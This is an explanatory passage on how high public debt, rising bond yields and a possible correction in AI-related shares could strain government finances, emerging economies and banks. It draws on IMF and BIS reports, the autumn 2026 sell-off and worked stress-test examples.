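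The stronger reaction is suggestive, but two other recent changes could also have made investors care more about future debt. Inflation returned, and the Federal Reserve stopped buying bonds and let many of its own mature. It is hard to know how much of the stronger reaction would remain if inflation settled at the Federal Reserve's target.

Evidence from other countries provides some support for the IMF's view. In an August BIS bulletin, *High public debt in the Americas*, Amaral, Guerra and colleagues (2026) found that high debt and interest costs make risk premia more sensitive to deficits. A risk premium is the extra yield investors demand for bearing a risk, such as default. The result held whether or not countries let their currencies float freely. High debt also made short-term inflation expectations react more strongly to changes in risk premia, and higher inflation expectations give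 central banks a reason to keep interest rates high.

High debt alone doesn't make investors nervous. For years, Japan had the highest debt ratio among large economies and some of the lowest yields, but its central bank was buying bonds on a huge scale and inflation was close to zero. Investors are likely to react more strongly to high debt when inflation is already a concern and governments have to find private buyers for their bonds, as they do now.

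Investors have long accepted lower yields on US Treasuries, which they regard as exceptionally safe and easy to sell. The IMF warned in April that this safety premium was shrinking. If it disappeared, the US government would pay more to borrow even if expected interest rates and inflation stayed the same.

### A harder job for central banks

High debt can also make it harder for a central bank to bring down inflation. When the central bank raises rates, households and companies normally borrow and spend less. But the government also pays more interest to bondholders, who may spend some of it. The BIS described this effect in its annual report in June. It also described an opposing effect, in which higher interest payments worsen the outlook for public finances, risk premia rise and money becomes harder to raise. How quickly the debt matures helps determine which effect is stronger.

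*Public debt and monetary policy transmission* (Johns, Mehrotra and Zampolli, 2025) measures how public debt changes the overall effect of interest rate rises. It uses market movements around European Central Bank announcements to identify unexpected changes in euro area monetary policy, then tracks what followed in advanced and emerging European economies from 2001 to 2020. After rates rose, prices and inflation expectations fell less in countries with higher public debt than in those with lower debt, while output fell at least as much.

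A central bank in a heavily indebted country may therefore have to raise rates more to reduce inflation by the same amount. If prices there react half as strongly, it needs twice the increase, and the government pays more interest on a larger debt. Dabla-Norris and Valdes similarly warn that high debt and short maturities make restoring price stability harder and more costly for public finances.

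Maturity had a less simple effect in the European study than in the IMF's US estimates. Monetary policy had stronger effects where debt was very short or long than where it was in between. Johns and colleagues suggest that very short debt makes budgets more sensitive to central bank rates, while owners of long bonds lose more wealth when rates rise. With intermediate debt, extra interest income may offset some of those losses. The data end before the inflation of 2021 and 2022, so they cover a period when European central banks seldom had to fight the kind of inflation governments face today.

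### From large economies to poorer ones

A government that borrows carefully can still face higher yields because of deficits elsewhere. In the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor Report Annual Meetings, 2026* (2026), Valdes said that fiscal indiscipline in major advanced economies "travels to the rest of the world".

Treasury yields matter most because investors around the world use them as a benchmark. If a 10-year Treasury bond pays 4 percent, an investor may accept 7 percent on a developing country's dollar bond, with the extra 3 percentage points compensating for the higher risk. If the Treasury yield rises to 5 percent and the risk is unchanged, the investor will want 8 percent. Countries that depend on foreign lenders suffer most from such increases. In April the IMF estimated that when a larger supply of US debt pushes up Treasury yields, yields abroad rise almost one for one.

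How much a rise in US Treasury yields strains other countries depends on its cause. If yields rise because the US economy is booming, other countries can sell more to American customers, which helps them pay the higher interest. If yields rise because the US is issuing more debt, other countries don't get that help unless Americans spend the borrowed money on imports.

A stronger dollar can also add to the cost of debt owed in dollars. The IMF reported in April that emerging market currencies weakened against the dollar when the war began. If a country owes $10 billion and its currency loses 10 percent of its value against the dollar, the debt becomes about 11 percent larger in its own currency, even if the country borrows nothing more.

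Many emerging markets have still borrowed on good terms in 2026. Dabla-Norris and Valdes mention strong bond sales, higher commodity prices and narrow spreads. Some frontier economies, which are smaller and poorer than the main emerging markets, have regained access to international lenders. Curcio adds that stronger policies, domestic investors and longer debt maturities have helped emerging markets withstand the pressure.

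Narrow spreads can hide a large risk, however. Suppose Treasury yields rise from 4 to 5 percent, but a country's spread falls from 3 to 2.2 points because investors feel confident. The yield on its dollar bonds rises only from 7 to 7.2 percent. If investors then lose confidence and the spread returns to 3 points, the yield jumps to 8 percent. Dabla-Norris and Valdes warn that a change in investors' appetite for risk could widen spreads and sharply reduce how much these countries can borrow.

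Low-income countries are in a weaker position because foreign financing is already harder for them to get. Their debt averages only 47 percent of GDP, less than half the US ratio, but interest takes more than 15 percent of their tax revenue, up from around 9 percent between 2011 and 2019, AsiaOne reports. That leaves a smaller share of tax revenue for schools, clinics and other spending. They pay less interest as a share of GDP than the United States does, but many of them collect less than 15 percent of GDP in tax, and they can't count on investors to lend them more in a crisis.

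## Whether a fall in AI shares would help or hurt government borrowers

When share prices crash, investors usually move money into government bonds. This raises bond prices and lowers yields, so governments can borrow more cheaply. If an AI correction had this effect, two of the IMF's main risks, falling AI shares and rising government bond yields, would partly offset each other. But a correction would also reduce governments' tax revenue, and since 2020 bonds have often fallen together with shares.

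### The United States after 2000

The end of the dot-com boom is the best precedent for such relief. The S&P 500 lost about half its value between March 2000 and October 2002. As technology shares collapsed, the 10-year Treasury yield fell from about 6.5 percent to between 4 and 5 percent, as 许's *科技股暴跌、美债避险交易卷土重来？* (2026) notes. Inflation was low, so the Federal Reserve could cut its main interest rate from 6.5 to 1.75 percent in 2001 alone.

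The US budget got much worse anyway. Federal revenue fell from about 20 percent of GDP in 2000 to less than 16 percent in 2003. Interest payments fell too, from about 2.2 to 1.4 percent of GDP, but that saving covered only about a fifth of the lost revenue. Other spending rose by roughly 2 percent of GDP, and the budget went from a surplus of more than 2 percent of GDP to a deficit of more than 3 percent.

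Congress also cut taxes several times between 2001 and 2003, so the fall in shares caused only part of the drop in revenue. Its effect is clearer in capital gains tax, which investors pay on the profit when they sell an asset, because Congress did not change the main rate until 2003. Americans owed about $127 billion in capital gains tax for 2000 and about $49 billion for 2002. The difference was about 0.7 percent of GDP, almost as much as the government saved on interest.

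The government could afford the loss in 2000, when it owed investors only about a third of GDP. It now owes about three times as much relative to GDP and already runs a large deficit. A lasting fall in yields would also save it about three times as much as in 2000, so whether yields would fall matters more now than it did then.

### Why bonds became a worse refuge

There is good evidence that investors can no longer count on government bonds to gain when shares fall. Adrian, Kramer and Malik (2026), in *Stock-Bond Diversification Offers Less Protection From Market Selloffs*, find that bonds tended to do so for the two decades before about the end of 2019. Since then, bonds and shares have tended to fall together when markets come under stress. The pattern is clear in the United States and appears to varying degrees in Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom.

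In its April stability report, the IMF examined every period in which the S&P 500 fell by at least 5 percent. Between 2009 and 2020, shares lost about 9 percent on average in these periods, and Treasuries always gained. Since 2020, the average loss on shares has been about 17 percent, and Treasuries have often lost value too.

An investor with $60 in shares and $40 in 10-year bonds loses $12 if shares fall 20 percent. If bond yields drop from 5 to 4 percent at the same time, the bonds gain about $3 and the total loss is about $9. If yields rise to 6 percent instead, the bonds lose about $3 and the total loss is about $15.

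A simultaneous fall in shares and bonds matters most for funds that borrow on the assumption that one will offset losses on the other. They include risk parity funds, which spread risk evenly between shares and bonds and often borrow to buy more bonds. When both fall, such a fund has to sell some of each to reduce its risk. The IMF warned that investors may then trust only cash, in which case a fall in AI shares would raise government borrowing costs.

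Adrian and colleagues give two main reasons for the change. One is the inflation that followed the pandemic, when supply problems raised prices and slowed the economy at the same time. The other is the large number of bonds that governments have sold to cover their deficits. Some investors have looked for safety elsewhere, such as in Swiss francs or gold. The price of gold more than doubled between the start of 2024 and February 2026, but buying gold does not make it cheaper for governments to borrow.

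The IMF's figures cover only a few years, which include the worst inflation in four decades. Leaving out extreme events such as the panic of March 2020 didn't change the pattern, but the same test wouldn't work for inflation, because it is the suspected cause. Shares and bonds also often fell together in the 1970s and 1980s, when investors worried about inflation, which suggests that bonds could become a refuge again if inflation went away.

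The Council on Foreign Relations' *Rising Stock-Bond Volatility Correlation Is Undermining Global Risk Models* compares two indexes that measure how much investors expect share prices and Treasury yields to swing. Over the past year, the correlation between them has been above 0.5, a level that markets used to reach only briefly in a crisis. This is weaker evidence against bonds as a refuge, since expected swings in yields can also grow when bond prices rise sharply. It is still a problem for leveraged investors, who have to post more collateral when prices swing more.

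### What kind of shock an AI correction would be

Different shocks have different effects on the two parts of a 10-year yield, expected short-term rates and the term premium.

If demand weakens, companies sell less and inflation falls. Investors expect the central bank to cut rates, so yields fall, while lower profits reduce share prices. If oil becomes scarce, profits also fall, but inflation rises, so investors expect higher rates and sell both shares and bonds. If investors lose confidence in public finances, the term premium rises even when they expect the central bank to leave rates unchanged, and the higher discount rate reduces share prices.

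An AI correction looks most like weak demand, because hyperscalers would cut their orders. According to 龙's *10年期收益率单周骤降17基点！AI交易动荡重燃美债避险属性*, Afonso Borges of the Swiss bank Julius Baer expects a correction to lower inflation and bonds to protect investors again. John Briggs of the French bank Natixis adds that people who have lost money on AI companies' bonds will be less keen to buy new ones, which leaves more money for long Treasuries.

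A wider deficit would offset some of this relief, but probably not much. If a correction added 2 percent of GDP a year to US government borrowing for three years, long-term yields would rise by 0.12 to 0.24 percentage points, based on the usual estimate of 0.02 to 0.04 points for each percent of GDP. Even if investors reacted three times as strongly, the increase would be at most about 0.7 points. A recession that made investors expect short-term rates to average one point lower over ten years would still outweigh that increase.

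That comparison depends on the central bank being free to cut rates, which it isn't while energy prices keep inflation high. It also assumes that bad news about AI starts the correction. If a jump in yields starts it instead, by raising the discount rate, governments are already paying more to borrow by the time shares fall. Any later drop in yields would first have to reverse that increase before governments were better off.

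### The sell-off of autumn 2026

An early test of these ideas came almost as soon as the IMF published its reports. Treasury yields reached a 24-year high in early October. On 14 October, US inflation came in higher than expected, which would normally push yields up, but investors were more worried about CoreWeave, a heavily indebted neocloud. Its shares fell more than 17 percent that day, and the yield on its bonds rose above 15 percent. South Korea's main share index lost 9 percent the next day.

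Government bonds still served as a refuge for investors on at least one bad day for AI shares, 15 October. 中财网's *避险压倒一切！美债迎来“大翻身”……* (2026) reports that the US 10-year yield fell by 0.13 percentage points that day, to 5.06 percent, and Japan's fell by 0.07 points, to 2.93 percent. MarketWatch's *Traders pile into bonds and defensive stocks* (2026) reports that Treasuries were heading that morning for their biggest one-day rally in at least a year.

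Over the whole week, the 10-year yield fell by about 0.17 points and the Nasdaq-100, an index of large and mostly technology companies, fell by 5.5 percent. 龙 reports that the two had not both fallen that much in one week since April 2025. But some of the bond buying came from funds that follow price trends, not from investors seeking safety. These funds had bet heavily on falling bond prices and had to buy bonds to close those bets. Such purchases can bring yields down quickly, but they end once the bets are closed. On the Friday, oil prices jumped on news about the war, and for a time share and bond prices fell together.

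Inflation again drove bond yields in November. Strong price and jobs data made investors expect more interest rate rises, and on 12 November the 10-year yield rose 0.08 percentage points to 5.07 percent as shares fell again that morning, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026). On 23 November, Brady (2026) reported in *The stock market faces a worrying scenario* that the S&P 500 was more than 11 percent below its October high and the Nasdaq Composite about 18 percent below. The 10-year yield was still close to 5 percent. Bruce Lee, who runs a wealth management company, told Brady, "There should be a flight to safety and I don't see it."

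One possible reason is that foreigners have been buying less. Brady reports that America's trading partners bought 60 percent less Treasury debt in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier, and that Japan, the largest foreign holder, cut its purchases by 99 percent. These figures end before the sell-off, so they show that foreign demand was already weaker but don't show how those buyers responded once AI shares fell.

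The economist Robin Brooks blames public debt for high long-term US yields. In the week of the US midterm elections in early November, AI shares fell because investors feared tighter rules for data centres. Brooks (2026) points out in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* that two-year and 10-year yields fell that week, but the 10-year forward rate starting in ten years' time did not. He argues that if AI companies' borrowing had pushed up long-term yields, the forward rate should have fallen too. He concludes that it is high because investors want compensation for the risk in US public finances.

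His test is clever but rests on a single week, which also included a jobs report far stronger than forecast and an election that could have changed expectations about the deficit. A slump in AI lasting two or three years would also have little effect on interest rates in the 2040s, whatever had raised them before. Even so, if distant rates don't respond to an AI sell-off, a government gets cheaper two-year loans but little relief on the cost of its 30-year bonds.

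The IMF hasn't treated the sell-off as the correction it warned about. Georgieva said on 19 November that the IMF did not see a major correction yet but expected "perhaps a little bit more" (EconoTimes, *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise*, 2026). A week later, *The IMF's Tobias Adrian on the rise of new financial stability risks* (Jeffery, 2026) reported that Adrian saw fiscal strains, leverage, geopolitics, AI and tokenization as threats to the financial system's resilience.

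Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) reports that the 10-year yield stood at 5.08 percent by 2 December, which was only 0.11 points lower than at the close on 14 October. A government that refinanced debt worth 30 percent of GDP at rates 0.11 points lower would save about 0.03 percent of GDP a year. This saving probably understates the effect of the sell-off, since yields might have risen without it given the inflation data, but the gain is small either way.

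The sell-off continued on 4 December, when a weak US jobs report came out and the S&P 500 closed 1.4 percent lower and the Nasdaq Composite 2.3 percent lower, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026). Falls in Nvidia and other AI shares wiped out the market's gain for the week, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). A few more weak jobs reports would give the Federal Reserve a reason to stop raising rates, and bonds would then be more likely to gain while shares fall.

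### What governments would lose

The effect of an AI correction on tax revenue is standard public finance, and the IMF's October summaries don't trace it in detail.

Capital gains tax revenue falls by a larger percentage than share prices. Suppose an investor bought a share for $50 and sells it for $200. At a tax rate of 20 percent, she owes $30 on her gain of $150. If the price first drops by a third, to $133, her gain is $83 and she owes less than $17, so the government collects 44 percent less. If she decides not to sell, it collects nothing for the time being. Investors who sell at a loss can also use that loss to reduce the tax on other gains.

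Governments also collect income tax on the shares that technology companies give their employees. Employees usually owe tax on the shares' value on the day they receive them, so when share prices fall, the government loses revenue even if nobody is fired.

Tax on company profits could hold up better at first. Since 2025, US companies have been able to deduct the full cost of most equipment from their taxable profits in the first year. If a hyperscaler cancels an order for $70 billion of chips on which the chipmaker would have earned $40 billion, then at the 21 percent tax rate the government collects $8.4 billion less from the chipmaker. But the hyperscaler can no longer deduct the $70 billion, so if it is still profitable, it pays $14.7 billion more, and total tax revenue is $6.3 billion higher that year. This gain doesn't last, because the government later loses tax on whatever the chips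 would have earned, and on the wages and profits of everyone who would have built and run the data centre.

Slower growth does more damage to the debt ratio than any single tax. Take a government with debt of 100 percent of GDP, an average interest rate of 3.5 percent, nominal growth of 5 percent and a primary deficit of 3 percent of GDP. Its debt ratio rises by 1.6 points in a year:

(0.035 − 0.05)/1.05 × 100 + 3 ≈ 1.6

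Now suppose an AI correction lowers nominal growth to 3 percent and costs the government 1 percent of GDP in tax. Investors do buy its bonds, and it refinances a third of its debt at yields one percentage point lower, which brings its average interest rate down to about 3.2 percent:

(0.032 − 0.03)/1.03 × 100 + 4 ≈ 4.2

The debt ratio rises by 2.6 points more than it otherwise would. Slower growth adds 1.9 points and lost tax revenue adds 1 point, while cheaper borrowing subtracts only 0.3 points.

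The savings from lower yields grow as more of the debt matures and is refinanced. If growth recovered after a year and tax revenue after three, and yields stayed one percentage point lower throughout, the savings would make up for the damage after about six years, or sooner for governments with shorter-term debt. But yields might well rise again before then if growth and tax revenue recovered.

The example leaves out extra government spending. Unemployment benefits rise automatically in a slump, and banks, investors and companies may ask for help. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the US government could guarantee loans for AI infrastructure, then said the company was not seeking a guarantee. The government pays nothing on a guarantee unless the borrower fails, and an AI developer would be most likely to fail during a correction.

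The IMF warned in April that pressure from bond investors could limit how far governments with large deficits can use spending or tax cuts to fight a downturn. The slump would then last longer, and the lower growth would raise the debt ratio anyway.

### Emerging economies

Even a fall in AI shares that made borrowing cheaper for the United States could make it more expensive for poorer countries. In the World Economic Outlook, the IMF says that market stress could send investors into safe assets, widen the spreads that emerging economies pay, and weaken their currencies. The IMF was describing a general fall in asset prices, but a fall led by AI shares could have the same effects.

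Suppose an emerging economy's dollar bonds yield 8 percent, which is the 5 percent Treasury yield plus a spread of 3 points. A flight to safety lowers the Treasury yield to 4.5 percent, but frightened investors demand a spread of 4.5 points. The country then pays 9 percent on new borrowing, one point more than before, while the United States pays half a point less.

Spreads could widen a lot. According to the IMF's April report, the compensation investors demand for holding emerging market assets has often risen sharply when share prices fall or the dollar strengthens. Foreign money had also come mainly through carry trades, in which investors borrow in a currency with low interest rates and lend in one with higher rates. They earn the difference as long as exchange rates stay stable. A 5 percent fall in the higher-yielding currency can wipe out a year's profit, so investors tend to sell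 at the same time, which pushes the currency down further.

A weaker currency raises import prices, which can stop the central bank from cutting interest rates to support the economy. Hardware exporters such as Malaysia would also lose income. But countries that import oil and metals could pay less for them, since a slump in data centre construction would lower demand.

In the weakest countries, trouble in public finances could spread to the banks. When foreign lenders stay away, governments borrow more from domestic banks. The IMF found that in countries with very low credit ratings or none, banks' holdings of their own governments' debt grew from 15 percent of bank assets before the pandemic to 20 percent in 2025. It calculated that if governments failed to repay 40 percent of this debt, the banking system would need new capital in nearly half of the countries with ratings below investment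 grade or no rating. Governments would normally provide that capital, but these governments would have just defaulted.

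## What the IMF's scenarios and stress test show

IMF staff use two tools to estimate how much damage such shocks could do. In a model scenario, they change a few assumptions in the IMF's forecast, such as the oil price, and use a model of the world economy to estimate the effects. In a bank stress test, they estimate how much money each bank would lose in a bad scenario and how much capital it would have left. Capital is what would remain for a bank's owners after it repaid everyone it owes.

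The stress test in the IMF's October 2026 reports combines an AI correction with higher bond yields. The scenarios in the World Economic Outlook include one for commodity and bond markets and a separate one for AI.

### Two scenarios for the world economy

The AI scenario is optimistic, assuming that AI investment earns high returns, companies build more than the IMF forecasts, and productivity rises further and sooner. World GDP would be 0.6 percent higher in 2029 than in the main forecast, according to China Securities Journal's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026). The United States and Asia would gain most. China's GDP would be 0.7 percent higher, mainly because of domestic investment and its central place in Asian supply chains.

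A 0.6 percent gain in world GDP is worth roughly $700 billion a year at today's prices and output, but it would do little for public debt. If governments owe 100 percent of GDP and GDP is 0.6 percent higher, the debt ratio falls to about 99.4 percent. That is less than the ratio's rise of about 0.7 points in 2026 alone. Governments would also collect more tax, perhaps 0.2 percent of GDP a year by 2029, so an AI success on this scale would offset one or two years of rising debt.

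An AI correction wouldn't simply reverse this scenario, because productivity gains take years to arrive, whereas companies can cancel orders within months and share prices can fall in a day. Borrowing also makes losses worse, and nothing equivalent amplifies the gains in a gradual productivity boom.

Box 1.2 of the IMF's report, which covers the risks around the main forecast, has a separate table for the commodity and bond market scenario. The box gives the IMF's reasoning about these risks, but no figures for GDP, inflation or interest rates by region. If inflation lasts longer than expected, central banks keep rates high for longer, which raises borrowing costs around the world and could slow growth in the major economies.

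High commodity prices and high yields fit easily into one scenario. An AI correction fits less easily, since it would probably make commodities cheaper. That may be one reason to model it separately, although it could happen in the same year as the other two.

The same box shows the range of uncertainty around the IMF's forecasts for global growth and inflation, which indicates how likely different outcomes are. A scenario only describes what would follow from its assumptions, and it can be useful even if they are unlikely. Lawder reports that the IMF sees an increasing risk that growth will fall short of its forecast.

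### How the April scenarios turned out

The IMF's April scenarios can be used to check how reliable such exercises are. Its main forecast that month assumed that disruption from the war would fade by mid-2026. It also published two worse scenarios. In the adverse one, oil prices rose by 80 percent and gas prices in Europe and Asia by 160 percent. In the severe one, oil prices doubled and stayed at that level into 2027. Global growth fell to about 2 percent in the severe scenario, El Cronista reported.

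The war lasted longer than the main forecast assumed. By October the IMF's oil price assumption was close to the one in the adverse scenario, which the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) put at $100 a barrel:

| | Average oil price, 2026 | Global growth, 2026 | Global inflation, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, main forecast | $82 | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| April, adverse scenario | $100 | 2.5% | 5.4% |
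| October forecast | $95.74 | 3.1% | 4.7% |

The oil price rose about three-quarters of the way from the level in the main forecast to the level in the adverse scenario. If growth and inflation had moved in proportion, growth would be about 2.6 percent and inflation about 5.2 percent. The IMF now expects growth to be half a percentage point higher than that and inflation half a point lower. The comparison is rough because the adverse scenario included more than a higher oil price.

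AI investment made up for part of the damage, and energy markets also adapted. The IMF estimates that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz would have cut global growth by 0.9 percentage points if suppliers had not responded, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). Gulf producers found other routes, other countries pumped more, and oil users drew on stored supplies. The world economy also needs less oil per dollar of output than it used to. Together, these changes reduced the damage to about 0.3 points.

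The IMF's scenarios may not be too gloomy, because some of the world economy's protection against the oil shock is temporary. Oil inventories and AI investment have both cushioned the shock. Xinhua reports that inventories are falling towards levels at which prices could jump, and if AI investment dropped, the world economy would lose that cushion too.

Even the size of the shock is hard to predict a few months ahead. In July, after ceasefires and a memorandum between Iran and the United States, oil futures implied an average price of $78 a barrel for 2026. In October, the IMF assumed an average nearly $18 higher. Since half the year had already passed by July, oil in the second half would have to cost about $35 a barrel more than traders had expected. The IMF still raised its growth forecast slightly between July and October.

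The OECD's *General assessment of the macroeconomic situation* estimates that if oil, gas and fertiliser became 10 percent cheaper from the second half of 2026, global growth in 2027 would be 0.1 percentage points higher and inflation 0.3 points lower. If price rises have the opposite effect, in proportion, a 22 percent rise would lower growth by about 0.2 points and raise inflation by about 0.7 points. The differences were larger in the IMF's adverse scenario, where oil was 22 percent more expensive than in its main forecast, growth was 0.6 points lower and inflation was 1 point higher.

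The difference probably comes mostly from the assumptions. The IMF's scenario also had a large jump in gas prices, and its figures are for the year of the shock, not the year after. Such differences make it hard to compare two institutions' scenarios by their headline results. The OECD also modelled a "prolonged disruption" case, which assumes no peace agreement until well into 2027 and, like the IMF's April scenarios, is mainly about energy.

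### A stress test with everything at once

The adverse scenario in the IMF's October stress test combined an energy price shock, higher inflation and bond yields, and a fall in AI shares. The world's banks as a whole would keep enough capital. But banks with 22 percent of global banking assets would end up below their regulatory capital requirements, according to Vamvakidis and Wu.

This doesn't mean that banks would lose 22 percent of their assets, or that these banks would fail. Consider a hypothetical bank with $60 billion of capital. Regulators compare its capital with its risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. If these come to $500 billion, the bank's capital ratio is 12 percent. Suppose that in the scenario it loses $25 billion on loans, $10 billion on bonds and $5 billion on other investments, but still earns $12 billion from its ordinary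 business:

(60 − 25 − 10 − 5 + 12) / 500 = 6.4%

International rules set a minimum of 4.5 percent for the highest-quality capital, plus a buffer of 2.5 percent, for a total of 7 percent. The bank is $3 billion short of that. It can still repay everyone it owes, but regulators will restrict its dividends, and investors will wonder whether it could survive another shock.

The economy suffers if the bank responds by lending less. Without new capital, it has to cut its risk-weighted assets by about 9 percent, to $457 billion, to get back to 7 percent. If banks with 22 percent of global banking assets all made the same cut, worldwide bank lending would shrink by roughly 2 percent, unless stronger banks took over some of the customers. Some would, but they probably wouldn't take the riskiest customers, such as an indebted AI firm.

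The same bank would do much better if investors moved from AI shares into government bonds. If it gained $10 billion on its bonds instead of losing $10 billion, its capital ratio would end at 10.4 percent. So whether bonds protect investors in an AI correction also matters a great deal for banks. The IMF assumed that yields rise, which is the more dangerous case and a sensible choice for a stress test.

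Because the IMF imposed the shocks together, the test only estimates what banks would lose if an AI correction and a rise in bond yields both happened. It can't show that either would cause the other.

A year earlier, the share of banking assets at banks below their limits was 18 percent. The rise to 22 percent could reflect weaker banks, the change in scenario between the two tests, or both. The IMF's *Online Annex Chapter 1* (2025) describes a stagflation scenario, a slump with high inflation. The new test added an AI correction, so banks might have done worse even if their finances had not changed. To separate the two causes, the IMF would need to apply the same scenario to both years' balance sheets.

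### When banks lend to other lenders

The 22 percent may also understate the danger, because banks lend to hedge funds, private credit funds and other nonbank financial institutions that could get into trouble at the same time. These institutions hold around half of the world's financial assets. Adrian (2025) reported in *Growth of Nonbanks is Revealing New Financial Stability Risks* that many banks in the United States and the euro area had exposures to them that exceeded the banks' core capital.

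Those exposures have kept growing. US loans to nonbanks rose by 18 percent this year, and exposures to private equity and private credit rose by 30 percent, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *IMF report details a financial system with rising risks and vulnerabilities* (2026). The site is far more pessimistic about capitalism than the IMF, but its article quotes the IMF's judgement that these exposures "do not appear to pose systemic risks on their own", though the IMF added that they could cause meaningful losses under severe stress.

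An 18 percent rise in loans to nonbanks doesn't make a safe bank dangerous. If a bank's loans to nonbanks equal its capital, losing 5 percent of those loans means losing 5 percent of its capital. If the loans then grow by 18 percent and capital stays the same, the same loss rate means losing 5.9 percent.

Banks also usually lend to these funds on cautious terms. Suppose a private credit fund has lent $100 million to companies, using $60 million from investors and $40 million from a bank with first claim on the fund's assets. The fund's loans would have to lose more than 60 percent of their value before the bank lost anything. This protection is the best argument that private credit makes banks safer than lending to the same companies directly would.

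However, a bank can come under pressure without losing money on a single loan. Many nonbanks have credit lines, which let them borrow up to an agreed amount whenever they want. They are most likely to use these when money is hard to find elsewhere. Suppose the bank with a 12 percent capital ratio has lent $50 billion to nonbanks and promised them another $30 billion. While the borrowers look safe and the credit lines are unused, all of this might add only $13 billion to the bank's risk-weighted assets. If the borrowers then draw the whole $30 billion and become risky enough for the loans to count in full, it adds $80 billion:

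60 / (500 − 13 + 80) ≈ 10.6%

The bank's capital ratio has fallen by 1.4 percentage points, although everyone is still repaying their loans. Any real losses would come on top.

In 2025 IMF staff tested this situation across many banks, assuming that nonbanks became riskier and used all their credit lines. Banks holding about 10 percent of banking assets in the US, and 30 percent in Europe, would then see their capital ratios fall by more than one percentage point. A bank with a ratio of 12 percent could tolerate that loss, but one that the main stress test had already reduced to 7.5 percent would fall below the limit.

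An AI correction could set off a chain of such calls for money. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that direct-lending funds, which lend to companies without a bank in between, have promised some borrowers money on demand. A data centre developer that can no longer sell bonds might ask for that money. If the fund doesn't have the cash, it would have to draw on its own credit line at a bank or refuse other borrowers. The developer's trouble would then spread to a bank that never lent to it, or to a company with no connection to AI.

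The failure of one fund can also cost banks a lot if they don't know how much it has borrowed elsewhere. Archegos, an investment firm, had borrowed heavily from several banks to bet on a few shares, and none of them could see its whole position. When it collapsed in March 2021, the banks lost more than $10 billion, over half of it at Credit Suisse. World markets barely reacted, so even a very large loss at one bank doesn't always spread. An AI correction would be more dangerous because many funds could lose money on similar investments in the same week.

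### What a stress test can miss

A bank can pass a stress test and still fail soon afterwards. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia comfortably passed Europe's test in July 2011, but governments had to break it up that October, after investors became worried about its holdings of southern European government debt and stopped lending to it. The test had counted only part of the possible losses on those bonds, and it mainly assessed banks' capital rather than their ability to keep borrowing.

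A stress test can also miss a risk if its scenario assumes the opposite. In February 2023 the Federal Reserve published a severe scenario for its annual test in which interest rates fell sharply, as they usually do in a recession. A month later, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed because interest rates had risen. It had invested heavily in long bonds, and when it sold some at a loss of $1.8 billion, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. The bank was not due to take part in the test, but the banks that did would have appeared to gain on their bonds because the scenario had rates falling.

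The IMF's adverse scenario avoids this mistake by including higher bond yields, but the result still depends on how much they rise. If yields rise by one percentage point, the hypothetical bank above loses $10 billion on its bonds and ends at 6.4 percent. If they rise by half as much, it loses about $5 billion and ends at 7.4 percent, above the limit. A headline figure such as 22 percent depends on many such choices, so it is better evidence of where weak banks are than of how many would fall below their limits in a real crisis.

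Ordinary bank stress tests also capture fire sales poorly. They usually assume a path for share and bond prices and calculate the resulting losses, but in a real sell-off, forced sales push prices down further. A hedge fund that has to sell government bonds quickly can cause losses for banks that have never lent to it. A test can include some of this effect by assuming larger price falls from the start, but choosing their size requires a good estimate of how much everyone else will sell.

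Regulators have tried to account for firms other than banks in their tests. In 2024 the Federal Reserve examined what would happen if five large hedge funds failed at once, and found that the largest US banks would lose between $70 billion and $85 billion, which they could absorb. The same year, the Bank of England asked roughly 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would react to a sudden market shock. It then combined their answers and asked how they would react to the result. Some funds were counting on repo loans that banks said they would not provide. A test of banks alone wouldn't reveal this, because banks appear safer when they refuse to lend.

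The IMF acknowledges that good results for banks as a whole can hide "pockets of weakness", as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site, and that some banks' growing links with nonbanks could make them fragile. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend limiting the concentration of banks' lending to AI companies, private credit funds and other nonbanks, and requiring extra capital for these loans. If the hypothetical bank had to hold $4 billion more capital, it would finish the test at 7.2 percent instead of 6.4. But loans would then be somewhat more expensive in normal times, and some borrowers might move to lenders that regulators watch less closely.

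The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, similarly judges that high capital ratios support euro area banks but that nonbanks are vulnerable to losses on many investments at once. Like the IMF, it warns that circular financing makes the real demand for AI hard to gauge. Anyone designing a stress test needs an estimate of that demand to decide how far AI profits and share prices could fall.

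## What the IMF told governments to do about their finances

In 2009 and 2020, governments borrowed heavily to limit the damage from a crisis. The IMF doubts that they could do as much today, because debt, inflation and borrowing costs are all high. It wants them to rebuild their fiscal space before the next shock. Fiscal space is the room a government has to spend more or tax less without endangering its access to borrowing.

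Investors are still willing to lend. Curcio quotes Georgieva, the IMF's head, as saying that "markets are functioning". But borrowing to support the economy has become more expensive. Suppose a government with debt of 100 percent of GDP borrows another 5 percent of GDP to fight a slump. At an interest rate of 1 percent, which many governments paid in 2020, interest on the new debt costs 0.05 percent of GDP a year. At 5 percent it costs 0.25 percent of GDP, which most governments could still afford. The bigger danger is that the new borrowing makes investors nervous and pushes up yields. If yields rise by half a percentage point, the government eventually pays another 0.5 percent of GDP a year on its existing debt.

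### Advice for richer and poorer countries

Dabla-Norris and Valdes want the large advanced economies with high debt to adopt concrete measures as part of credible multi-year plans based on realistic assumptions. A law that raises the pension age from a given year would count as concrete, but a promise to "find savings" would not.

A government can keep all its promises and still miss its target if its assumptions are unrealistic. For example, if it owes 100 percent of GDP and the economy grows by 4 percent a year in nominal terms instead of the expected 5 percent, its debt ratio will be nearly 5 percentage points higher than planned after five years, even before counting lost tax revenue.

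Independent fiscal institutions, which check a government's forecasts or make their own, may help governments manage their finances. Lane (2026), in *The next decade of the EU’s economic governance framework*, presented research that links them to less optimistic budget forecasts in EU countries between 2000 and 2018. Another study he cited links them to budget balances better by more than half a percent of GDP. These links may partly exist because governments that have decided to control their deficits are also more likely to set up such institutions.

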